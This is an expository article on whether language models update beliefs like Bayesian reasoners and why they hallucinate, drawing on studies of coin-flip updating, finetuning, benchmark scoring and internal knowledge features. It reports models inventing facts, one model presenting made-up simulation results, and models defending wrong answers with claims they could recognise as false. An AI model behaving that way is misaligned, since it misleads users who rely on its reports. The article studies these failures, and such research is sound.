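A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed but unknown rate behind a series of coin flips must have the martingale property, meaning that, given what it has seen, it makes the same prediction for the next flip as for any later one. The 11th flip and the 50th depend on the rate in the same way, so a learner that has seen only ten flips has no reason to predict them differently.

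The property also means that a learner cannot teach itself anything by inventing data. Suppose it starts from a uniform prior and sees six heads and four tails, so that it expects heads with a probability of 7/12. It then imagines one more flip. An imagined head would raise the prediction to 8/13 and an imagined tail would lower it to 7/13. Weighted by how likely the learner thinks each flip is, the average is

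(7/12) × (8/13) + (5/12) × (7/13) = 7/12,

which is where it started. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it does so, the verdict on the drug may depend on which patient it fills in first.

The experiments tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some settings, GPT-4. Each model received real observations and then generated additional observations itself.

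| Data | Observations seen, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50, then 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 50, then 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100, then 50 | All models tested failed clearly except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other settings |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80, then 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

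Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that the long runs are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. A model that makes an error at one step in 100 will make at least one error in 63 percent of runs of 100 steps. The failures on shorter runs are therefore stronger evidence for their conclusion. On coin flips, GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, possibly because of instruction tuning.

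Forgetting old flips would not cause these failures, so the models that failed must have had some other fault. The discounted formula passes the test for any value of γ, even though it gives different answers when the same flips come in a different order. If γ is 0.5 and the counts are two heads and one tail, the prediction is 67 percent. An imagined head raises it to 80 percent and an imagined tail lowers it to 40 percent, and the weighted average is still 67 percent. Forgetting might still explain why the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with new data than a Bayesian learner's would.

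A model can break these rules and still predict fairly well. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model predicts the next observation than a Bayesian learner does. After they adjusted the models' probabilities slightly to rule out extreme values, the gap after 256 coin flips was 0.020 bits per flip for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Predicting 58 percent heads for a fair coin would produce a gap of about 0.020 bits. They traced the models' sensitivity to order to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position.

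Chlon and colleagues correctly argue that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction but need not make predictions much worse. However, a small loss is weak evidence that a model weighs the flips correctly. By a rough calculation, a reasoner who used only 32 of the 256 flips would also lose about 0.020 bits per flip.

### Updates of the wrong size

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested how seven open models update their beliefs over the course of a conversation. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model received up to 100 coin flips one at a time, along with the running totals, and predicted the next flip. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent. When a coin landed heads 25 or 75 percent of the time, larger models frequently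 went too far toward 0 or 100 percent.

Part of the overshoot may come from how the question was asked. The model had to answer with one letter for heads or tails, and the researchers treated the probability of each letter as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, a forecaster is right most often by calling heads every time. A model that answers this way will look overconfident even if it has estimated the coin's bias well.

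Another possible cause is that a model settles on one hypothesis and ignores the others. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns of heads and tails. At some point the model switched sharply from judging the sequence random to judging it non-random, which they take as evidence that it selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over several. The sharp switch is not conclusive, because averaging can also produce one. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern against a fair coin, so a reasoner who averages would go from 10 to 90 percent confidence in six or seven flips.

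Neither explanation accounts for the effect of the number of flips per message. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, but 15 points with ten.

BayesBench also tested whether models can use what they infer. In one task, the prompt described four types of film viewer by their average ratings, with labels in place of film titles. The model then received a new user's ratings, estimated which type the user was and predicted how they would rate another film. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

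| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models inferred the type better, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full range of ratings, including those for the film in question, whereas the prompt contained only averages and left that film out. But models of every size had the same disadvantage, so it does not by itself explain why the larger ones were further off.

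A medical task produced a similar gap. Simulated patients reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the right reporting style a probability of about 80 percent, but they did not reliably use this to judge how urgent the case was. Even when the patient was accurate, models got 54 to 95 percent of the urgent cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies. In both tasks, putting a model's own inference into the prompt improved some models' predictions, which suggests that those models had the information but did not apply it without being reminded.

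A model can therefore identify the latent context and still give the wrong response. Gupta and colleagues found a good match between models and Bayesian updating, but Samanta and colleagues consider that match "highly circumstantial".

### What 64 flips are worth

A later experiment helps explain why these studies disagree. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a prediction from its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a fair coin, but the next flip should change the estimate from two flips far more.

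In the experiment, models saw a set of old coin flips followed by 16 new ones. The experiment measured how strongly the final answer depended on the share of heads in the old flips (a) and in the new flips (S). The weight of the old flips is then 16 × a/S. For a Bayesian reasoner who has seen 64 old flips, a is four times S, so the weight is 64.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters weighted 64 coin flips as if there were only 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one. When the prompt gave only the totals, the weight ranged from 9 to 151 flips. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Suppose half of the 64 flips are heads, and then 12 of 16 new flips are heads. From a uniform prior, the estimated chance of heads should rise from 50 to 55 percent. With a weight of 20, it rises to 61 percent, and with a weight of 151, only to 52 percent. The same model can therefore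 update too much or too little, depending on how the prompt presents the evidence.

The prompt's layout and wording mattered too. The 16 new flips had no effect on Llama 3.1's prediction of the next flip when they continued the line of old ones, but they did when they were on a separate line. When predicting the next flip, the model followed a list of flips closely and almost ignored a stated rate, but it did the opposite when the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. The models in the coin-flip study that seemed to disregard a stated bias may therefore have registered it without applying it to the next word.

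Li and colleagues propose that large language models estimate a belief afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence for it. This fits the other results. The models usually update in the right direction, because the text shows which outcome is more common, but the size of the update depends on the order and form of the evidence.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models weigh evidence correctly and go wrong only because of their priors. A defender could reply that layout is itself a clue, since a new line in ordinary text often introduces something new. But an explanation that allows 64 flips to count as 9 in one case and 151 in another could fit almost any result.

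### Recent models and written reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from older or smaller models that answered immediately. The martingale test stopped at GPT-4, and BayesBench included none of the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues did test three commercial models from 2026 on their coin task. The table shows the weight these models gave to 64 flips, and results for open models.

| Model | Flips listed one by one | Totals only |
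|---|---|---|
| Two open Qwen3 models, without reasoning | 16 to 45 | 23 to 103 |
| Three open Qwen models, after written reasoning | 58 to 67 | 58 to 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning off | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest reasoning setting | 66 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to correct weighing in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave too little weight to totals. These three models' replies do not show how they reached their answers. The open models wrote out their reasoning, and in nearly every case they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. When they miscounted, their answer was based on the wrong count.

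Reasoning also helps when the evidence is more complicated than a count. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret a result. Five open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, failed to update accurately without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

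In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and reported made-up results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

These models only had to apply Bayes' rule to numbers in the prompt. An altered riddle contains no such numbers, so the model has to detect the changed wording and estimate how much it matters. The nearest equivalent in the study was a game of Twenty Questions, in which the models supplied their own probabilities for how each animal would fit each answer. Reasoning greatly improved the match between their updates and those probabilities, but even Gemma 4, the best of them, stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. Filbry and colleagues measured only consistency in this game, so a model could pass with poor probabilities as long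 as it combined them correctly.

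## Why do models invent facts when they do not know?

A question about an obscure fact contains almost no evidence about the answer, unlike the prompts in the coin-flip experiments, where the issue was how much weight a model gave the evidence. If the fact was also missing from the training data, the model has nothing to retrieve, and the best reply is "I don't know".

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but each gave a name that could plausibly be shortened to initials. Hallucinations are often the type of answer the question calls for, with made-up content.

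### What a network falls back on

Researchers had generally expected neural networks to behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to drift toward the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that ignores the input. What counts as best depends on the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training:

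| What the network predicts | Loss function | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| The class of an image or text | Cross-entropy | Each class's share of the training labels |
| The reward for each possible choice | Mean squared error | The average reward for each choice |
| A number and its uncertainty | Gaussian negative log-likelihood | The average label, with an uncertainty that matches the spread of the labels |

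The experiments covered eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. After training, the networks received shifted versions of these inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, or skin images from another country. To measure each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the optimal constant solution. This held for all three loss functions, and for both transformers and the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

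The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The product reviews were the only text data, and the researchers tested just the reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less certain about inputs they get wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and then adds biases, which are the same for every input. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so it produces a weaker signal, which weakens further from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

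Suppose a network is trained on images that are 80 percent dogs and 20 percent cats, and its log-odds for "dog" are a bias plus a signal from the image. The bias is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

| Image | Signal | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | +6 | 99.9% |
| Clear photograph of a cat | −6 | 1% |
| Unfamiliar style of drawing, showing a cat | −0.3 | 75% |
| No signal at all | 0 | 80% |

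Bayes' rule has the same form, since the log-odds after seeing the evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. A network that reverts to the constant therefore resembles a reasoner who finds a strange input uninformative and falls back on the prior.

The resemblance does not hold in some cases. Adversarial images of handwritten digits, which are altered on purpose to make a network misclassify them, produced a stronger internal signal than ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the output toward the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

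Signal strength therefore measures how well an input matches the features a network has learned, which is only a rough guide to how informative the input is. A careful reasoner would learn less about someone's age from a speckled photograph, but wouldn't conclude that the person is older. The drift toward the constant makes many errors predictable, but it doesn't show that networks weigh unusual evidence correctly.

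A cautious prediction also does not guarantee cautious behaviour. In one experiment, a program earned 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 points, on average. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier never abstained, because its training labels contained only classes, so it had to name one even when it gave each a probability of 10 percent.

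### The best blind guess

A language model learns a large amount in pretraining, before it is finetuned (trained further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) to answer questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the finetuning examples include questions that the model's pretraining knowledge doesn't cover.

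Suppose that an example asks for the birthday of someone who never appeared in pretraining, and gives the correct date. No general rule would lead the model to that date. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like, in this case a day and a month. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess". It is the distribution P over answers that minimises

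Σ loss(P, correct answer),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar finetuning examples. In other words, it is the optimal constant solution for the questions the model cannot answer. Their hypothesis was that a finetuned model gives this response to any unfamiliar question.

They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TriviaQA, trivia questions with short answers. They first put the questions to the base model to find out which were unfamiliar. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent, and a TriviaQA question did if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. They then finetuned several copies of the model, changing the answers paired with the unfamiliar questions.

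| Answers to unfamiliar questions in finetuning | Response to new questions as they became less familiar |
|---|---|
| MMLU: A, B, C and D equally often | Approached 25% for each letter |
| MMLU: only B and C, equally often | Approached 50% for B and 50% for C |
| TriviaQA: the correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA: "I don't know" | "I don't know" more and more often |
| TriviaQA: "I don't know" for some questions, whether familiar or not | No change with familiarity |

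On familiar MMLU questions, both models still favoured the correct letter. The last two TriviaQA models were trained on "I don't know" equally often, but only one learned to give that reply to the right questions. Which questions the replies are paired with therefore matters more than how many there are in the training data. To learn this pairing, the model must also have some internal signal that a question is unfamiliar. That signal acts as a latent context, and the model gives the response that was paired with it in finetuning.

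This experiment is some of the best evidence for the inference view, because the researchers changed the training statistics and the errors changed as predicted. Favoring B and C is a poor guess on a new exam whose answers are spread evenly, but the finetuning data supported it. The experiment also suggests how a careful developer could cause hallucinations by accident. If experts write correct answers to questions that the base model has no information about, finetuning on those answers trains the model to give a specific answer even when it lacks the information.

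The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

In one version of the experiment, abstaining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if its expected score, 5p − 3, was above 0, where p is the probability of being correct. That requires p to be above 60 percent. In the other version, abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, so answering was better whenever p was above 0.

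| Probability that the answer is right | Expected reward for answering | Best choice if abstaining earns 0 | Best choice if abstaining costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.95 | Abstain | Answer |
| 25%, as in a blind guess among four options | −1.75 | Abstain | Answer |
| 60% | 0 | Either | Answer |
| 90% | 1.5 | Answer | Answer |

As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme abstained more, while those trained with the second guessed at random. The same base model could therefore learn either to abstain or to guess, depending on the reward for admitting ignorance.

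These experiments used one fairly small model, finetuned for one task at a time. Kang and colleagues also note that the hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a model may have learned that a chemist was Hungarian and worked in the 1920s, and a good guess would combine these facts with the general pattern of such answers.

### Generating a statement and judging one

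The blind-guess experiments explain why models invent facts after finetuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that pretraining already pushes models toward producing false statements, even if every sentence in the training data is true. It compares the task of producing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

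The judging task is a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then says

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

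Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to them.

Take 1,000 equally common people, with one true birthday and 364 false ones each. Suppose that a model has learned 800 of the birthdays and, for the other 200 people, considers every day equally likely. Each statement about those 200 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The model therefore rejects 200 true statements, a fifth of the true half of the test, and misjudges 10 percent of the whole. There is no miscalibration, because the model and the training distribution both give 80 percent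 of their probability to the 800 known birthdays. The theorem implies an error rate of at least

2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0 = 19.7%.

The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9 percent, so the bound is nearly exact here.

In the example, the training distribution gives 20 percent of its probability to true statements that the model rates below the threshold. A calibrated model must also place 20 percent of its own probability below the threshold. The true statements there are few, and the model gives each one a very low probability, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

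A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If only 5 percent of the training responses are "I don't know", its δ is 95 percent, so the theorem doesn't require it to make any errors. Pretraining discourages this, because whenever δ is not zero, multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by the same factor, and rescaling the rest, would lower the training loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ.

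### Facts that appear only once

The pressure to invent facts depends on how many facts the training data leave out. Nobody can count these directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate based on the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If there are many of them, many other items probably remain unseen. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, there is about a 20 percent chance that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday is not in the collection.

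Kalai and Vempala had used this idea in a 2024 paper, and the later work extends it to questions and to replies such as "I don't know". In the extended version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99 percent, any model trained on N examples then satisfies

err ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. People sometimes summarise the result as "models get wrong the facts they saw once". This is slightly misleading, because a model may well memorise a fact it saw once. The bound concerns the unseen facts, and the facts seen once only help to estimate how many there are.

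The third term makes the guarantee weak for small collections. If a fifth of the examples are answered only once and the model is calibrated, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the bound is below zero) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

Consistent with this theory, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeat each capital many times, but they do invent birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn. We would expect such varied answers if the model spread its probability over many dates rather than storing one false date.

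A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to each possible birthday has drawn the correct conclusion from its data, but it can still state a false date, even without distribution shift. This happens because a program picks one of the dates and prints it without its probability. "She was born on 15 June" looks the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 99 percent or 0.3 percent, so the reader can't tell how uncertain the model was.

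### Objections to the theory

The strongest assumption of the 2024 proof is that facts are arbitrary. Birthdays fit this assumption, because nothing else about a person reveals them. But a name may suggest a nationality, and a nationality a language, so a model that uses such patterns can be right about facts it has never seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the proof's assumptions themselves imply that new statements are likely to be false. The bound therefore applies better to birthdays than to subjects whose facts follow more patterns.

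*Innovation* (2026) also points out that one version of the 2024 bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence, but only by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are.

The theory also fails to predict invented references, which have been among the best-known hallucinations. Books and articles appear in many places, such as library catalogues, personal web pages and the reference lists of other works, so few references should occur only once. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is a lower bound and that errors can have other causes, such as networks storing facts less reliably than databases do. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that a low share of once-seen facts does not show that a model will be accurate. They also cite experiments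 by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucinations, once-seen facts and calibration.

By contrast, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration. It disagrees with Kalai and colleagues mostly about what calibration means. Kalai and colleagues mean that the model's probabilities for whole statements match how often those statements occur in text, whereas for Hu, Zhang and colleagues the relevant kind of calibration is that a model's confidence reflects whether it is correct. A base model can be calibrated in the first sense even when the sentences it produces are not calibrated in the second.

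A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It answers very few questions but never hallucinates. Some argue that hallucination is unavoidable for any model, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. That proof does not show that models must invent facts, because always having the right answer is a much higher standard than never inventing one.

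The theory also leaves out latent context. It assesses responses using only the prompt, so it does not cover cases where someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The altered riddles pose a similar problem, because the theory explains why models make things up but not why they misread what someone wants.

### Why post-training leaves some of the guessing in place

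Post-training reduces these inventions and could remove them, since developers can reward models for admitting ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models holds back progress. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is the same incentive as in the reinforcement learning experiment where abstaining was penalized as much as a mistake.

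"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, though possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained invented facts.

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still give far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right but 20.8 percent wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions.

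Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations by having a model answer each question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The table, calculated from their reported scores, gives the percentage of SimpleQA questions each model got right and wrong in February 2026.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
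|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed a third of the wrong answers for Claude Opus 4.5 and about two thirds for the others. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they do not show how much of the guessing those scores cause. Leaderboards influence developers, who choose the data and rewards that shape a model, and the experiment did not trace those steps. Another result suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better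 by saying "I don't know" every time. A model that could accurately judge its chance of being right should have adjusted to the penalty. Training on accuracy may have left the models with a habit of guessing, but they may also have overestimated how often they were right.

### A model's own words as evidence

An invented fact can lead to further errors because everything a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next token. The model processes its own words much as it processes text from someone else.

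In training, it is reasonable to treat a sentence like "she was born on 15 June" as good evidence about the birthday, because people who write it have usually looked it up. Suppose that such statements in biographies are right 98 percent of the time, and that a model with no information about a person picks 15 June at random from 365 days. Once the model has written that, the training statistics imply a 98 percent chance that the date is right. The real chance is still 1 in 365, because the model's choice didn't depend on any fact about her.

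*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses this problem in models that learn to act by imitating an expert who has information they lack. Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. In every recording, the opened box holds the prize. A model trained on the recordings has to choose at random, but after reaching for the left box it will predict with certainty that the prize is inside. The paper calls such mistakes delusions. In theory, the remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which can change what happens next but give no information about the hidden facts the expert knew.

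This is a particularly clear case of sensible inference applied out of context. The model gives the sentence the weight that its training data justify, but the author has changed. The words may be identical to those in a training document, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs would not flag them.

Experiments with chatbots fit this account. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. After a wrong "no", a model might list factors that do not multiply to the number. When asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The models had often made claims they could identify as false,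 to support an answer they had already given.

Another possible reason for this behaviour is that the model has learned that explanations agree with what comes before them, because people who write an answer and then explain it nearly always defend it. The model would then defend an answer without treating it as likely to be true. The experiment does not distinguish between the two reasons, and both would come from the training data.

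A model's own text can also help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The letters it wrote were reliable, so it was right to use them. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for text they have produced themselves, which gives them a chance to learn that their own statements can be wrong. How much this helps probably depends on whether errors lower the reward. A wrong sum leads to a wrong final answer, but an invented birthday in a long biography may go unnoticed.

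### Internal signs of knowing

The blind-guess experiments implied that a model has some internal sign of whether a question is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later found such signs in Google's Gemma 2 models, as reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many features. Some features were active when the text named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others when it named one that the model could not.

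The researchers tested whether the model used these features by changing their strength. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version decline to answer questions about entities it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about entities that did not exist or that it did not know. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training connected an existing sign of ignorance to declining to answer.

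*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the model a factual question, features that lead it to decline are active by default, and recognising a well-known name suppresses them. The model declined when it was asked about an invented name, but made up an answer when the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer.

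This arrangement suggests how some hallucinations start. A name may appear often enough in the training data for the model to recognise it, even though the data contain little else about the person. Recognition then suppresses the default refusal, and the model answers without the information it needs. Familiarity with a name is a reasonable clue that the model knows about the person, since the people named most often are usually those most written about. But it doesn't show that the model knows the particular fact in question, much as speckled noise in a photograph gave the age-estimating network no information about age.

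A model's behaviour can also show which questions it is likely to get wrong. Under normal instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 percent of the SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess if unsure, it declined only 1.5 percent, and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. About 9 percent of the extra answers were right, compared with 43 percent of the answers it gave under normal instructions. The model had therefore mostly declined the questions on which it would have done worst, although it still got more than half of the others wrong.

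Post-training does not always preserve such signals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse afterwards.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Models now know considerably more, and the best also make fewer false statements relative to true ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from economically important fields. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial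 Analysis, 2025).

By autumn 2026, the top scores in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, compared with an earlier high that year of 57 percent for GPT-5.5.

The scores also show how often the models give a wrong answer when they do not have the right one. Fable 5.1's index of 46 is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. That is about two thirds of the 32 percent it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the three highest results for accuracy, so it got at most about 66 percent right and 12 percent wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to at most about a third of the questions it could not answer correctly, and mostly declined the rest.

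The benchmark's hallucination rate measures this tendency as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model does not get right. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' earlier ranking from 2026, at 17 percent, but was not among the most accurate models, so a low rate does not require unusual knowledge. A knowledgeable model can also have a high rate if it usually gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one.

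These figures show that greater knowledge has done little to reduce guessing in at least one leading model. If Fable 5.1 had declined every question it answered wrongly, its index would have been 68 instead of 46, well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the questions are deliberately difficult, the figures do not measure how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

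## Why do models answer the common version of a question instead of the one asked?

Models also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test, only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

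The models have very probably learned that the car has to be at the car wash, but they seem to have answered the more common question of how to travel a short distance. On the inference view, they did this because the common question has a higher prior. But the person says in the prompt that they want to wash a car, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why this evidence did not outweigh the prior.

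### Common sentences in cipher

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues systematically tested language models for such errors. They chose tasks with one right answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Puzzle forums use this cipher to hide hints, so it is common online. A shift of 12 places is no harder to decode, but it is much rarer.

A perfect decoder has no use for knowing which sentences are common, but a decoder that sometimes misreads letters does. When one coded sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, for illustration, that "changed" is 200 times as common as "chanted" in such a sentence. The best guess then depends on how reliably the model reads the letters:

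| Odds by which the letters favour "chanted" | Probability of "chanted" |
|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 9% |
| 100 to 1 | 33% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 83% |
| No possibility of misreading | 100% |

If the model's reading is unreliable, "changed" is the better guess. People who write in cipher mostly encode ordinary sentences, so correcting toward ordinary sentences will remove more errors than it causes.

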